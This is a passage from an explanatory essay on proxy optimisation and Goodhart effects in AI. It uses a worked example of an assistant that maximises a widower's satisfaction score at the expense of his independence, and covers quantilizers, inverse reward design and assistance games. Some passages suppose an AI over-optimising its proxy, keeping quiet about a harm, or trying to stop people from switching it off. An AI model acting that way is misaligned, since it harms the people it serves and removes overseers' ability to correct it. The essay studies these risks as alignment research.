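If people sincerely come to value the score, it isn't obvious why they are worse off. Nguyen concedes that capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks, since many people buy a Fitbit because it will motivate them. His argument is convincing about people who are bored and exhausted, but a good satisfaction survey might also detect their boredom and exhaustion. It is less convincing about people who are captured and thriving, and he acknowledges that such people can exist.

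Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases, but thinks the harm comes from how hard people pursue the simplified measure. He argues that a proxy may be acceptable if nobody optimises it too much. Value capture also makes mistakes harder for an AI designer to discover. If the widower came to care only about his satisfaction score, he would see nothing wrong with 100 and 0, and the company would lose its best chance of hearing about the mistake.

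### Whether there is a true value to miss

All these arguments compare the score with V, as though there were a single fact about what the widower values. In his forum post *Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner denies that there is one. People are physical systems, and working out what they want requires a model of them. Several models may fit everything a person says and does, and Steiner sees no reason why one of them must be the true one. He concludes that an AI should learn values without looking for a unique right answer, and should also learn how people want to be interpreted.

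Suppose that one model of the widower is √a + √b, and another, which fits his behaviour equally well, is √a + 2√b.

| State (a, b) | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (20, 80) | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| (50, 50) | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| (100, 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Whether moving to 50 helped him depends on the model, and on Steiner's view there may be no answer. But under every model, 100 and 0 is worse than where he started. Maximising satisfaction can therefore be a mistake even if he has no single set of true values.

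Steiner expects the models to diverge most in situations unlike anything people have lived through. He thinks human preferences break down there, so an AI should avoid pushing the world into such situations. A commenter objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI to invent new technologies. A booking assistant can easily follow Steiner's advice, but an AI that transforms medicine may be unable to.

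### Adding measures and setting limits

A company could survey users about their independence as well as their satisfaction. This would help the widower if the company weighted the two roughly right, but anything it still didn't measure, such as his daughter's feelings, would then compete with two targets instead of one.

It could also set a minimum instead of a weight. The AI Safety Book describes an "artificial conscience", a separate model that estimates how each action affects wellbeing and marks an action down heavily if the estimate falls below a threshold. With a similar rule for the widower's independence, any minimum from 20 to 80 would leave him at least as well off as he started, so the designer would not need to choose it precisely. But the designer would still have to think of independence and find a way to measure it.

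Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI that leaves every attribute outside its proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. But the widower's assistant already uses all 100 points of effort, so it could not raise his satisfaction without reducing his independence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that a large set of unlisted attributes is hard to protect.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation with a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of taking the top one. If it picks from the top 1%, an option that a random choice from all options would pick once in a million times has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. This protects well against rare spikes but less well against omissions, which affect ordinary options too. An assistant that picked at random from the top tenth of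 values of a, between 90 and 100, would give the widower an average V of 11.9, better than 10 but still below his starting point.

### Changing the score as harms appear

Companies do revise their measures, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and then added surveys. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a person who looks at the world at regular intervals and then changes the proxy or switches the AI off. Under their rule, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the change in true value per unit of resource, and revises the list as conditions change. For the widower, the designer would reward satisfaction until both sensitivities are equal, at 50 and 50, and then stop.

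Regular revision works only if the AI doesn't waste resources and makes changes slowly relative to how often it is checked. If the assistant raised satisfaction by 10 points between checks, the company could stop it at exactly 50. If it raised satisfaction by 70 points, the first check would come at 90, after V had already fallen to 12.6. In theory, combining regular revision with an AI that leaves unlisted attributes alone leads to the best possible state.

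Neth's objection is hard to answer. To calculate sensitivities, the designer has to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true value, and someone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. He would rather the designer stop when things seem to be getting worse, look for a better proxy and start again, which requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving.

People may not be able to rely on noticing that things are getting worse and switching the AI off. Problems can stay hidden for a long time, as they did for the foresters, whose harvests looked excellent for decades. Things can also get worse for unrelated reasons, so a company might switch off an assistant that was helping the widower when the real cause of his decline was his neighbour's death. A capable system might also try to prevent people from switching it off.

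### Keeping the AI uncertain about the target

Instead of treating its score as the goal, an AI could treat it as evidence about the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2017, called inverse reward design. The AI asks which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write this proxy for the situations she had in mind:

P(V given U) ∝ P(U given V) × P(V)

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that comes across lava when its designer had planned only for grass and dirt paths. Her reward function didn't cover lava because she never expected the robot to meet any, so the omission isn't evidence that lava is harmless. A cautious robot therefore goes around it.

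The widower's assistant could reason similarly. If every test user kept about 80 points of independence, the designer had no reason to mention it. Suppose the assistant thinks the true goal is equally likely to be √a or √a + √b. It would then maximise the average of the two, √a + ½√b, and settle at 80 points of satisfaction and 20 of independence. This gives a V of 13.4, which is no better than at the start but much better than the 10 it would reach if it were certain that only satisfaction mattered. If it thought independence was 90% likely to matter, it would stop at about 55 and 45, very close to the best result. But if it never considers that independence might matter, being uncertain about the goal won't lead it to preserve any.

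In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI's goal is whatever the person wants. Only she knows what that is, and the AI learns about it from what she does. Its uncertainty about what she wants can give it a reason to let her switch it off. If a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, going ahead without asking her is worth 2 on average. Letting her veto it is worth 6 if she always judges correctly. If she is wrong in more than 40% of cases, going ahead is better, so whether the AI defers depends on how reliable it estimates her judgement to be.

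Such an assistant would also have a reason to tell the widower why his daughter rings less often, since his reaction would help it learn what he wants. An assistant certain that only satisfaction matters might do better by keeping quiet.

But learning goals from behaviour is difficult. Cross and colleagues cite work showing that nobody can deduce an irrational person's preferences from behaviour alone. The widower may stay at home because he likes it or because he is afraid of falling. Schmer-Galunder gives the example of Balinese men who bet a large part of a year's income at even odds on a clearly outmatched cock. An observer who saw only the bets might conclude that the men were bad at judging birds, when they were showing loyalty and saving face. Asking people would help, but toddlers, hens and future people can't explain themselves. An assistance game with the widower also gives his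 daughter's interests only as much weight as he does.
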